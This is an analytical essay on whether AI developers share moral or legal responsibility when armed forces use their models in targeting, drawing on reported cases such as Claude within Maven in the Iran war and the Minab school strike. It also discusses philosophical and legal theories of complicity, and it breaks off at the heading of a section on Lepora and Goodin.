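# Moral and Legal Complicity of AI Developers in Military Harms

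## How does a commercial AI model come to be used in war, and who is involved?

Complicity is responsibility that comes from contributing to, or taking part in, another's wrong. Lawyers and philosophers have mostly developed the idea through cases involving getaway drivers, arms dealers, bankers and informers. Companies that train AI models are a newer case. Armed forces now use general-purpose commercial models, the same ones that write code and summarise contracts, inside systems that help them find and attack targets. If an armed force uses such a model to kill unlawfully or otherwise violate people's rights, the company that trained it may share the responsibility. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether it does, and under what conditions.

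Complicity is hard to judge partly because the developer, the company that trains a model and supplies or releases it, rarely deals with the people who fire the weapons. A second company, called an integrator, usually builds the model into a larger product, such as a military targeting platform. A cloud provider runs the computers, and many military staff use the product.

### From training to strike

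In the best documented case, US Central Command used the Claude models, developed by the American company Anthropic, in the war against Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026.

Anthropic supplies the model, Claude. Large language models like Claude learn from a very broad body of web text, books and code, and this training need not have anything to do with war. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir, a data-analysis company, announced that American intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude through Palantir's AI Platform. Palantir supplied the platform and an environment accredited for classified work, and Amazon Web Services supplied the underlying cloud. The announcement listed uses such as processing large amounts of data, finding patterns and reviewing documents. In it, Palantir's chief technology officer said an American insurer had used Claude on the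 platform to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours, and promised the government the same advantage.

Palantir also integrates the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Maven grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project that Google helped build but left in 2018 after its employees protested. By 2024, Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models, which are separate from Claude, mark possible targets in satellite and drone footage with a yellow box, and analysts check the labels. A user can then pick a target, compare the available aircraft or launchers by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch its effects, all on one screen.

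Accounts differ on what Claude does in this system. According to CSIS, language models let analysts ask questions in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and develop possible courses of action. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) calls Claude an add-on, a sophisticated interface that does not itself recommend targets. But Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of targets and rank them by strategic importance. Both accounts could be true, since Klare is describing Maven and Claude together. The difference matters a great deal for a developer, because helping someone search a database is a smaller contribution than proposing whom to attack.

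Military staff then carry out the targeting process, which Defense One, following the journalist Shashank Joshi, divides into six steps. A commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places like schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets with munitions, a lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of various strikes would be, planners turn the database into a war plan, and an operations staff issues orders to the units. Pentagon policy requires humans to select every target. By the time a missile is launched, three companies and half a dozen military offices have been involved.

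An integrator can gain new military users and customers long after a developer first signed with it. At the DefenseTalks conference, a Pentagon official said Maven had over 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January 2026, and another said it had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Poland has since bought the platform too (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

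The developer supplying the military can also change. In 2026 Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of Claude and kept its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which shut Claude out of military contracts. A federal appeals court upheld that exclusion on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). A judge in San Francisco had found a separate designation unlawful in August (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have meanwhile agreed to provide their technology on classified networks.

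### What the software is for

"Military AI" covers tasks that vary widely in how directly they are connected to a killing. Most of the systems at issue here are decision-support systems, which gather data and suggest targets or actions to the people who decide. Armed forces use them mainly before and after the use of force, in planning, targeting and assessing attacks, according to the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026).

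Intelligence analysis is the task furthest from the trigger. The software sorts footage, counts vehicles or summarises documents, and the appeal is obvious: an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Target suggestion goes further, since here the software nominates a person or an object for attack. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, give the example of a system that flags someone because the pattern of that person's daily life correlates with the patterns of suspected targets. In weapon selection the software proposes the munition or the unit for a target already on the list. The start-up Scale AI has advertised a chatbot that helps with this choice, Defense Llama, a version of Meta's open-weight model Llama.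 (Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's further involvement, so a chain of this kind may have no contract at its start.)

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone activates it. It doesn't have to contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

For a developer, the important distinction seems to be between this last task and the other three. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a soldier attacks the civilian, whereas a decision-support system that makes the same mistake hurts nobody until a person accepts its output and acts on it. The developer of a decision-support system can therefore always point to someone else who made the decision.

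Whether a system supports human decisions or acts as an autonomous weapon depends partly on how the armed force uses it. People tend to trust a machine's output over their own judgement, which is known as automation bias, and they have less chance to resist it when they must decide quickly. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a decision-support system effectively becomes an autonomous weapon when its operator passively approves recommendations. They also point to the American Patriot missile system, which falls into either category depending on whether it is set to manual or "auto-fire" mode. Software used for intelligence analysis can affect targeting too, because filtering what an analyst sees shapes which targets anyone considers.

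### Four questions about one strike

Suppose an army bombs a clinic. A decision-support system containing a commercial model had summarised old records as though they were current, and an officer had approved the target in a few seconds. Asking who is responsible combines at least four questions.

One question is whether the developer is morally blameworthy, meaning that the company or people in it acted wrongly given what they knew and could have done. This requires neither a court ruling nor a broken law. A second is whether an individual, such as an officer, engineer or executive, is guilty of a crime. A prosecutor must prove what that person did and their state of mind. A third is whether the company owes the victims compensation. Civil courts decide this, and claimants usually face a lower standard of proof than prosecutors do. The last is whether the state has broken its own duties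 under treaties and customary law.

A state's legal responsibility, individual criminal guilt and moral blame do not always go together. The state may have failed in its duty to check the target even though nobody in its army committed a crime. The developer may deserve blame for selling a summariser that it knew muddled dates, even though no statute makes that an offence. A supplier may therefore have done wrong even if nobody is convicted, and a state's violation does not by itself make its suppliers criminals.

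### Some legal vocabulary

Criminal law distinguishes the principal, who commits the main crime, from the accomplice, who contributes to it. If a general orders the shelling of a village to kill its inhabitants, the general is a principal, and the dealer who supplied the shells for that attack may be an accomplice. Lawyers usually call the accomplice's part aiding and abetting.

For either of them, a prosecutor must prove both conduct and a mental element, which is what the law requires the person to have intended, known or foreseen. The dealer's conduct is delivering the shells, and the mental element includes knowing what the general means to do with them. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, notes that an accomplice's conduct can be remote from the crime in time and place, so a developer's distance from the battlefield is not a defence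 in itself. The mental element is harder to prove. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". Recklessness, a weaker state of mind, is seeing a serious risk and going ahead anyway. Negligence, the failure to notice a risk that one should have noticed, is generally not enough for a war crime.

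Whether the principal has done anything wrong depends largely on international humanitarian law, the law on how wars may be fought. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Frequently asked questions* confirms that this law applies to AI as it does to any other means of warfare. Three of the law's rules matter most here.

- **Distinction:** attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, so a crew may bomb a radar station but not the school next to it.
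- **Proportionality:** attackers must hold back if they expect harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage, so they may not bring down a full apartment block to destroy one parked truck.
- **Precaution:** attackers must take constant care to spare civilians and do what is feasible to verify their targets, so a staff that can get a recent picture of a supposed barracks must look at it before striking.

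*The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, an article on AI and proportionality, stresses that attackers must take every available precaution before and while they weigh civilian harm against military advantage. If that is right, a computer's estimate of likely civilian deaths, however good, cannot replace those precautions.

### Lawful, mistaken and deliberate strikes

These rules do not forbid every attack that kills civilians, and the questions to ask about a supplier depend on the kind of attack.

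If attackers strike a real military target with proper precautions, and the civilian deaths are not excessive, they have not broken humanitarian law, so under that law there is no violation in which a supplier could be complicit. Anyone who objects to the developer's part must do so on other grounds, perhaps that the war itself is unjust or that the law permits too much.

Attackers who honestly mistake a school for a barracks will usually not be guilty of intentionally attacking civilians, though their state may well have failed in its duty of precaution. The American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war seems to have been a mistake, since preliminary findings point to outdated intelligence. Chatham House, the London policy institute, reaches a similar conclusion about an operator who has little time and no means of checking how an AI system identified a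 network as military. If the network turns out to be civilian, the operator is unlikely to be criminally liable. In such cases, the main questions about the developer are whether its model contributed to the error and whether the company had tested for such errors and warned its customers about them.

A deliberate attack on civilians changes all of this because someone has committed a crime, and the developer's responsibility depends on how much its model helped and on what the company knew or intended. The quality of the product is no defence, since a more reliable model is more useful to people who mean to kill civilians.

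### Crimes with AI and harm that nobody intended

Coco draws a related distinction between violations committed *with* AI and violations committed *by* AI. In one of Coco's scenarios, an intelligence officer oversees a system that flags people by ethnicity and religion, aware that others might misuse it. The government then uses the flags to round up and detain members of the group. Because people commit this crime using software as a tool, the ordinary law of principals and accomplices applies, and the officer may count as an accomplice if the law requires only knowledge.

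Suppose an autonomous weapon behaves in a way nobody intended or foresaw, and kills civilians. The legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch call this a "hard AI crime", one that cannot be traced to any person's wrongful act. Coco, like most writers on the subject, rejects punishing the machine, because it cannot form an intention. But then there is no principal whose crime an accomplice could have aided. This makes a developer hardest to hold responsible as an accomplice in autonomous attacks, perhaps the use of AI that people fear most.

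Some people could still be criminally liable. A programmer who designs a weapon to hit civilians is a principal who uses a machine to commit the crime. Coco also considers a general who sends an autonomous weapon into a city knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before. The general could be guilty as a principal wherever recklessness is enough, as it was for the war crime of attacking civilians at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The Rome Statute generally requires more than recklessness.

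Decision-support systems fall between the two. A human approves the strike, so there is always someone who could be the principal. But if that person honestly believed a false output, there may again be no crime of attacking civilians, and so nothing for the developer to be an accomplice to. The victims are then left with the other three questions, about blame, compensation and the duties of the state. They may have better evidence than victims of older weapons had, because users of digital technology in general, as Chatham House observes, leave a retrievable record of what each of them did.

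## What is known about commercial AI in actual strikes?

The public knows less about commercial AI in actual strikes than the volume of reporting suggests. Armed forces rarely publish their software's records, and the United States may not even record whether it used AI in a particular airstrike, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. Outsiders therefore depend on leaked company files, anonymous officials, a few public statements and lists of the dead. They can usually tell from these that a company's software was somewhere in the system. A supplier's responsibility depends partly on whether the software affected who was bombed, which is much harder to tell.

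### Microsoft and OpenAI in Israel's war

*Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) is an Associated Press investigation from February 2025, based on internal documents, company data and interviews with current and former Israeli officials and company employees. It found that in March 2024 the Israeli military used Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence nearly 200 times as much as it had before the week leading up to the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. By July 2024 the military had doubled the data it kept on Microsoft's servers, to more than 13.6 petabytes. Its use of Microsoft's computing power rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war.

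The Israeli military bought OpenAI's models from Microsoft through its Azure cloud platform. OpenAI told the reporters that it had no partnership with the Israeli military. That may well be true, because a military can use a developer's models under this arrangement without being the developer's customer.

An Israeli intelligence officer told the reporters that the military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages gathered through mass surveillance. Analysts could then search the text, for example for a passage in which one person gives another directions, and compare it with Israel's own targeting systems to work out a location. In this account, the military used commercial tools to prepare the evidence and separate Israeli systems to suggest targets.

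Even so, a mistake in preparing the evidence can lead to the wrong target being chosen. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its transcription and translation model, sometimes produces text that nobody spoke, including violent rhetoric. An intelligence officer said he had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic into Hebrew. The Israeli military says an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations, and analysts and senior officers examine each target independently. It also says its AI tools produce more targets faster without becoming less accurate.

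Mednick and colleagues could not connect any of this to a particular strike. The usage data did not specify which OpenAI models the military ran, so they don't show whether it used Whisper heavily. In the published account, the officer who described the translation errors did not name the company whose software made them. The 200-fold increase could have started from very little use before the war, and the figure doesn't separate targeting from office work. The article opens with the claim that American companies helped Israel to track and kill many more alleged militants more quickly. The officers' testimony makes that plausible, but the usage figures alone can't establish it.

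### Claude and Maven in the Iran campaign

The evidence about the system is better for Iran, because American officials have praised it publicly. Klare reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that the Maven Smart System had replaced "eight or nine systems". Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US Central Command, credited AI tools with sifting vast amounts of data in seconds. Neither was describing Claude in particular.

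Most accounts of the first day mention 1,000 targets, but they do not all count the same thing. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays a Bloomberg report that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* reports that Maven produced more than 1,000 strike options. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets. The number of targets struck can differ from the number proposed by software, because planners may strike a base that has been on their lists for a decade and may not strike every target it proposes.

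The Decoder's version would matter most to Anthropic, but other reporting contradicts it. According to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, Claude "does not directly create targets", which agrees with Defense One's account. It works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. On this account, someone still had to turn a point of interest into a target, though the difference between a point of interest and a suggested target may be small when an officer has minutes to look at it.

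The White House's total of 13,000 targets by 6 April raises a similar difficulty. The main categories Klare lists are more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. The White House called every target legitimate, while reporters documented wrecked civilian buildings. Nobody has published how many of the 13,000 came from software, let alone from a language model.

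In the first 100 hours, the United States and Israel declared more targets hit than the American-led coalition against Islamic State did in its first six months, according to an analysis by the monitoring group Airwars, cited by Newswav. If Stanley and Cooper are right about what their tools do, AI contributed to that pace even where it selected no targets, because a staff that can process a target in minutes can strike more of them in a day.

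It is less clear whether Claude was necessary for any of this. In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir has an obvious interest in telling customers that its platform works with any model. And even if the replacement went smoothly in the autumn, we can infer little from that about what Claude did in February.

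### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) reconstructed the events from dozens of local and foreign sources. The school had just announced that it was closing because of the war, and many parents had half an hour or less to fetch their children. The first missile hit at about 11.20. A Red Crescent doctor recalled that staff then moved a group of pupils into the prayer room, and that the second missile hit that area. Only a few of those sheltering there survived.

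The death counts still differ. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, although Egypt Independent gives their figure as 168 children and 14 adults. In March, American news reports put the toll at at least 165 (Michigan Public, 2026) or 175 (The Intercept's *Pentagon Report*, 2026). In April, the Minab prosecutor lowered the official total to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. By October, Airwars had recorded the names of at least 157 dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Iranian officials said rescuers could not at first identify about 40 per cent of the bodies, which probably explains some of the variation. The counts based on names deserve the most weight, and they are now very close.

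President Trump told reporters on 7 March, without offering evidence, that Iran had done it. A day later the open-source investigators Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks (ProPublica). Within days, officials described a preliminary American finding that the United States was responsible.

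The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that satellite images show builders gave the school separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. American databases continued to list the compound as a military site.

In September Bloomberg reported on an unpublished internal Pentagon review, whose findings Erfan relates in detail. An analyst had noticed the changes to the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system that did not connect to the main intelligence database. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had since cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff by roughly 90 per cent. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike. The order for a very large opening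 assault also left little time to check targets. Staff used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes, a task that had once taken hours. Some of them reportedly expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab.

The investigators criticised people for relying too heavily on AI, as one failure among several, and did not find that a model had picked out the school. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, goes further than these findings. A Russian summary of the same Bloomberg report, Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), lists excessive trust in AI alongside outdated intelligence and late updates to satellite images.

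Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. By November it was emphasising civilian protection in its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). Adding the function does not prove that the software was at fault, but it does suggest that Palantir could have built such a check before the war, so it is reasonable to ask why it did not.

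However, sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*). Both reports could be accurate if the warnings appeared in a different program from the one that staff expected to catch the error. But they have different implications for a supplier. If the software warned its users and they ignored it, most of the fault lies with them and with whoever set the pace. If they skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it, someone needs to explain why they thought so.

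Whether Claude played a part in the Minab school strike has not been established. The New York Times reported in March that investigators had examined whether an AI model or another data-processing program was to blame, and that officials thought ordinary human error in wartime was more likely. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* supports the officials' view on the grounds that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab compound was a fixed site that it had identified long before. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also concludes that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive role.

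But Klare describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, and still calls AI's role unclear. These accounts don't establish whether anyone asked Claude about the compound. They also don't rule out that a model summarised the outdated file accurately and so made it look more reliable than it was.

The United Nations' Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran judged the strike more severely than American officials had, finding in September "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes (Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026). The finding covers Minab and a strike on a sports complex and homes in Lamerd that killed 22 people (YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes*, 2026). The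 mission also found that Iran's own government had committed crimes against humanity.

Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the crime as "launching an indiscriminate attack" and writes that the mission believed the United States had targeted the school building intentionally. The mission rejected the idea that a missile meant for the neighbouring base had gone astray. The strike could still have been a mistake, because someone can aim at a building on purpose while wrongly believing that it is a barracks. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters report, says the mission found that American forces had acted recklessly, which fits a failure to check better than a wish to kill children.

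Lawyers can dispute whether a reckless mistake is a war crime. The mission is not a court, and it made its finding against the United States on reasonable grounds for belief, a standard well below the proof that a criminal trial requires. The Pentagon was still saying in September that the incident was under investigation, although CNN's sources said that Central Command had received the investigators' findings in April.

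### Early Maven in Somalia and Syria

Single strikes are hard to reconstruct, but studying many together might reveal more. Shabibi (2026) tried this for Somalia in *Maven's dawn*, a study that Airwars and The Intercept published in November. According to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the American military introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Maven then consisted mainly of its computer-vision models. Shabibi compared Airwars' records from the two years before that date and the two years after.

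The figures rose on every measure, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026):

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a deadlier average strike accounts for the other 19. If the average strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The change from one strike in seven to one in five is small for samples of this size and could easily be chance. Maven may still have contributed to the rise in deaths, since software that finds more targets may be one reason for more strikes. But a simple before-and-after comparison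 can't separate that effect from other causes.

Looser targeting rules could also explain a rise in civilian deaths, even without Maven. In March 2017 Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement to be nearly certain that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, the retired general who headed American special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for deciding whom to target "changed dramatically". The looser rules applied throughout the two years after Maven arrived but only for about nine months of the two years before.

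The Intercept ran the study under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, which suggests that AI caused the rise. Shabibi concludes more cautiously that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support this narrower claim. The article acknowledges that other factors contributed, and that the Pentagon discloses too little about which strikes used AI for anyone to isolate AI's role.

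US Africa Command disputed counts like these long before the study appeared. In 2019 it responded to an Amnesty International investigation by saying that the armed group al Shabaab used old or doctored footage and coerced residents into making false claims (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*, 2019). That response concerns how many civilians died and does not address what Maven did.

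Shabibi also recounts a single strike, which is better evidence about causation than the Somali totals. In October 2019 American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was on the compound, but Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to the survivor, Barakat, the three men inside were farm labourers going home from an olive press. Two died, and Barakat lost an arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

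The military has acknowledged Maven's role in individual strikes at least once. After attacks in Iraq, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

### Presence, use and effect

Evidence that a military system included a company's AI model does not show that anyone used the model in a given operation. Even if staff used it throughout the operation, it may not have changed any particular decision.

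The AP investigation shows that the Israeli military used Microsoft's and OpenAI's technology heavily during the war, and the officers' testimony connects Azure with the intelligence behind targeting. The investigation does not identify any decision that would have gone differently without either company's technology. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI, because the AP's data do not specify which of its models the military used.

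The case of Claude in Iran is similar. Several news reports are evidence that Claude was used alongside Maven during the campaign, though its use at Minab is unproven. Sankar's remark about Claude's replacement, if true, suggests that the campaign would have run much the same with another company's model.

The case against Palantir's software at Minab is stronger but unusual, because the software allegedly contributed by failing to give a warning. Whether that failure made a difference depends on what the planners would have done without Maven. They might have checked the compound by hand and seen the playground, or they might have relied on the same old file and struck the compound anyway, as part of a shorter target list. The Bloomberg account supports the suspicion that Maven's speed displaced a human check, but it does not show that the check would have caught the error.

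The Somalia figures are the weakest of this evidence, since they show only that Maven was at the base and that more civilians died afterwards. The clearest reported effect on a decision was at Barisha, where the software found a vehicle that observers had missed and the commander attacked. Yet several contractors helped to train Maven's vision models, and the published account does not identify whose model detected the vehicle. It was not a general-purpose model of the kind that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, and no comparable case involving those models is public. A log of any questions staff asked Claude about the Minab compound could settle what part, if any, it played in that strike, but the Pentagon has not released one.

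## When does helping with someone else's wrong make you morally complicit?

For most of the strikes described so far, nobody outside the military can show that a commercial model changed a decision. Whether that clears the developer depends on what complicity requires. Some philosophers hold that an accomplice must contribute causally to the wrong, while others think participating is enough. They also disagree about whether a helper must want the wrong to happen or need only know about it.

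### Kadish: guilt that depends on the principal's

In 1985 the American legal scholar Sanford Kadish gave a famous explanation of why the law needs a separate category for accomplices. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, traces this explanation to a view about free choice. Kadish argues that if a burglar acts voluntarily, nobody else has caused the burglary, because the burglar could have chosen differently. Other people can only influence it. Someone who lends the burglar a crowbar has therefore not caused the crime, and a law that punished people only for what they cause could not punish the lender. Complicity makes the lender liable for the burglary for having intentionally helped with it, and this liability derives from the burglar's.

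Kadish also noticed that some acts are "nonproxyable", meaning nobody can perform them through another person. Someone who gives a rapist access to the victim has not committed rape, however important the help was, so the law has to be able to describe what the helper did in some other way.

Intention matters a lot in this account. In *Reckless Complicity*, Kadish (1997) imagines a bedridden man who needs papers from his employer's safe and gives the combination to a career burglar, who can fetch them. The man sees a substantial risk that the burglar will use the combination again to steal, but decides that the papers are worth the risk. The burglar later empties the safe. The man was reckless, but he did not intend to take part in a burglary, so traditional law does not treat him as an accomplice.

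Kadish finds three considerations behind this rule. It ensures that helpers are about as culpable as the crime requires. It spares people from having to worry, as they go about their lawful business, what someone else might do as a result. And it reflects an ethic of individualism, on which other people's conduct is generally not one's own responsibility. For a company whose model has millions of users, the worry about lawful business is the best argument for the account, since a developer that had to answer for every crime its customers might commit could hardly sell anything. Kadish concludes, however, that only the ethic of individualism really stands in the way of holding reckless helpers liable, and regards that ethic as open to question. (Kadish still thought it unwise to extend the criminal law.)

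Bazargan-Forward uses two cases to argue against the idea that an accomplice's guilt must derive from the principal's. In the first, a man asks a friend to kill his enemy and puts the chance that the friend will do it at 60 per cent. In the second, he builds a killing machine that works 60 per cent of the time. The enemy dies in both cases. It is hard to see why the man should be responsible on different grounds, since each time he culpably did something that led to a death, even though in the first case it did so through the friend's choice. Kaiserman (2021) goes further in *Against Accomplice Liability* and argues for abandoning accomplice liability altogether.

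Deriving an accomplice's guilt from the principal's is also a problem when the principal has an excuse. *On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) discusses Sam, who makes Jim shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim's act is worse than Sam's, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress. The book concludes that an accomplice's blame should depend on how bad the wrong was, not on how guilty the principal is. According to *Rethinking Accomplice Liability* (Capps, 2024), American law has also moved some way from purely derivative liability because of cases in which the accomplice and the principal have different defences or states of mind.

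The distinction between a wrong act and a guilty agent matters when an officer bombs a clinic after honestly trusting a decision-support system's false output. A supplier who knew the output was false can be morally complicit if complicity requires only that the strike was wrong, but could not be if it required a guilty officer.

### Gardner: contributing through someone else

Alexander Solzhenitsyn wrote that a courageous person might have to let the lie come into the world, "but not through me". Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that a wrong can't come through someone who made no difference to it. Principals and accomplices both make a causal difference to the world, but only accomplices make theirs through principals.

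Gardner rejects the view that free choices interrupt causation. Someone who pays a hitman causes the victim's death, but is not the killer, because Gardner defines killing as causing death other than by contributing to a killing by someone else. By this definition, a parent who goes away for a month and leaves a toddler locked in the house without food has killed the child. If the parent instead fails to stop someone else from poisoning the child, the poisoner is the killer, though the parent may well be an accomplice. Gardner thinks failing to prevent a wrong can be enough for complicity but often isn't, since most people are better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's.

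In Gardner's view, someone can be complicit by giving help that the principal didn't need. Suppose a burglar borrows tools but could have broken in without them. Gardner counts the lender as an accomplice if the tools actually assisted, because the lender contributed to this burglary, even if the burglar would otherwise have committed a similar one. Whether a supplier is justified because a competitor would otherwise have stepped in is a separate question. If the tools didn't assist at all, the lender only attempted to help. That may be wrong, but Gardner doesn't count it as complicity, just as a failed attempt at murder is not murder.

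This account is attractive because it ties responsibility to what happened to the victims. It also makes the gaps in the public evidence very important. If nobody asked Claude about the school compound in Minab, and nothing Claude produced affected the planning of that strike, then under this account Anthropic was not complicit in it, whatever the company intended when it signed up. It could still be complicit in other strikes.

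In Bazargan-Forward's counterexample, a villain asks other criminals for money to hire a hitman and receives hundreds of small donations, far more than the job costs. No donation was necessary, and one of them may never have been spent. Most people would hold all the donors responsible for the murder. Gardner could reply that the donors whose money the villain spent did assist, and that the others only tried to. But then a donor's guilt depends on which banknotes the villain happened to use, which seems arbitrary.

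### Kutz: taking part in a joint project

The philosopher Christopher Kutz builds a theory around cases in which no one person's contribution makes a difference. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. *Overdetermined Atrocities* (2012) recounts how three raids created a firestorm and killed tens of thousands of civilians. So many aircraft took part that each airman could say the city would have burned without him. In *Complicitous Accountability* (2000), Kutz still holds every participant accountable for the firestorm, because each intentionally took part in the bombing.

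Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, sets out Kutz's principle that people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally participate in the wrong those others do or the harm they cause. They are accountable for what the group does together, regardless of how much difference they made. Kutz therefore rejects the common assumptions that we answer only for harms to which we made a difference and that we answer only for events we could control. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, suspects that the cases in which these assumptions fail account for most of the world's evils.

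The key idea is a "participatory intention", an intention to do one's part in something that a group does. In Kutz's example, one person buys the wine for a picnic and another buys the cheese. Neither purchase is itself a picnic, but each person acts so that there will be one, and afterwards each can say "we had a picnic".

Kutz applies this to people who would rather not know what their work is for. In one case, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that it puts some of them into landmines. He may be sceptical about the company's ends, but Kutz still counts him as complicit because he keeps working with the company towards those ends. In another, Miriam, who has pacifist leanings, does university research on a technology that the Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She says that she only works in the lab, but Kutz replies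 that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. These cases are the best argument for the theory, since almost everyone in a large organisation can say something similar about their own work.

Pauer-Studer agrees with Kutz's verdicts but doubts that an appeal to psychology can support them, because some people deceive themselves so well that they feel no tension between their work and their account of it. Pauer-Studer would ask whether Miriam's description of her job is coherent, given the aims and rules of the institution where she works. The answer doesn't depend on how Miriam feels. For a developer, this means giving more weight to what its contracts and customised products are for than to what its executives say they intended.

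Jensen (2020) argues that an intention to participate does not make someone liable in war if it has no causal effect. An airman might report for the Dresden raid fully intending to fly, but his plane never leaves the ground. His intention reflects badly on him, but it is much less clear that he is accountable for the deaths in the way that the crews who flew over the city are.

Requiring people to join in a wrong can also exclude some who seem complicit. Bazargan-Forward describes a passer-by with a grudge against a bank who sees robbers at work inside and distracts a police patrol so that the robbers can finish. They never learn of the help, so the passer-by hasn't acted jointly with them, but still seems to be an accomplice. Kutz's principle specifies when participants are accountable and leaves room for other grounds of accountability, but a theory of participation alone doesn't explain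 this case.

### Lepora and Goodin: complicity by degrees

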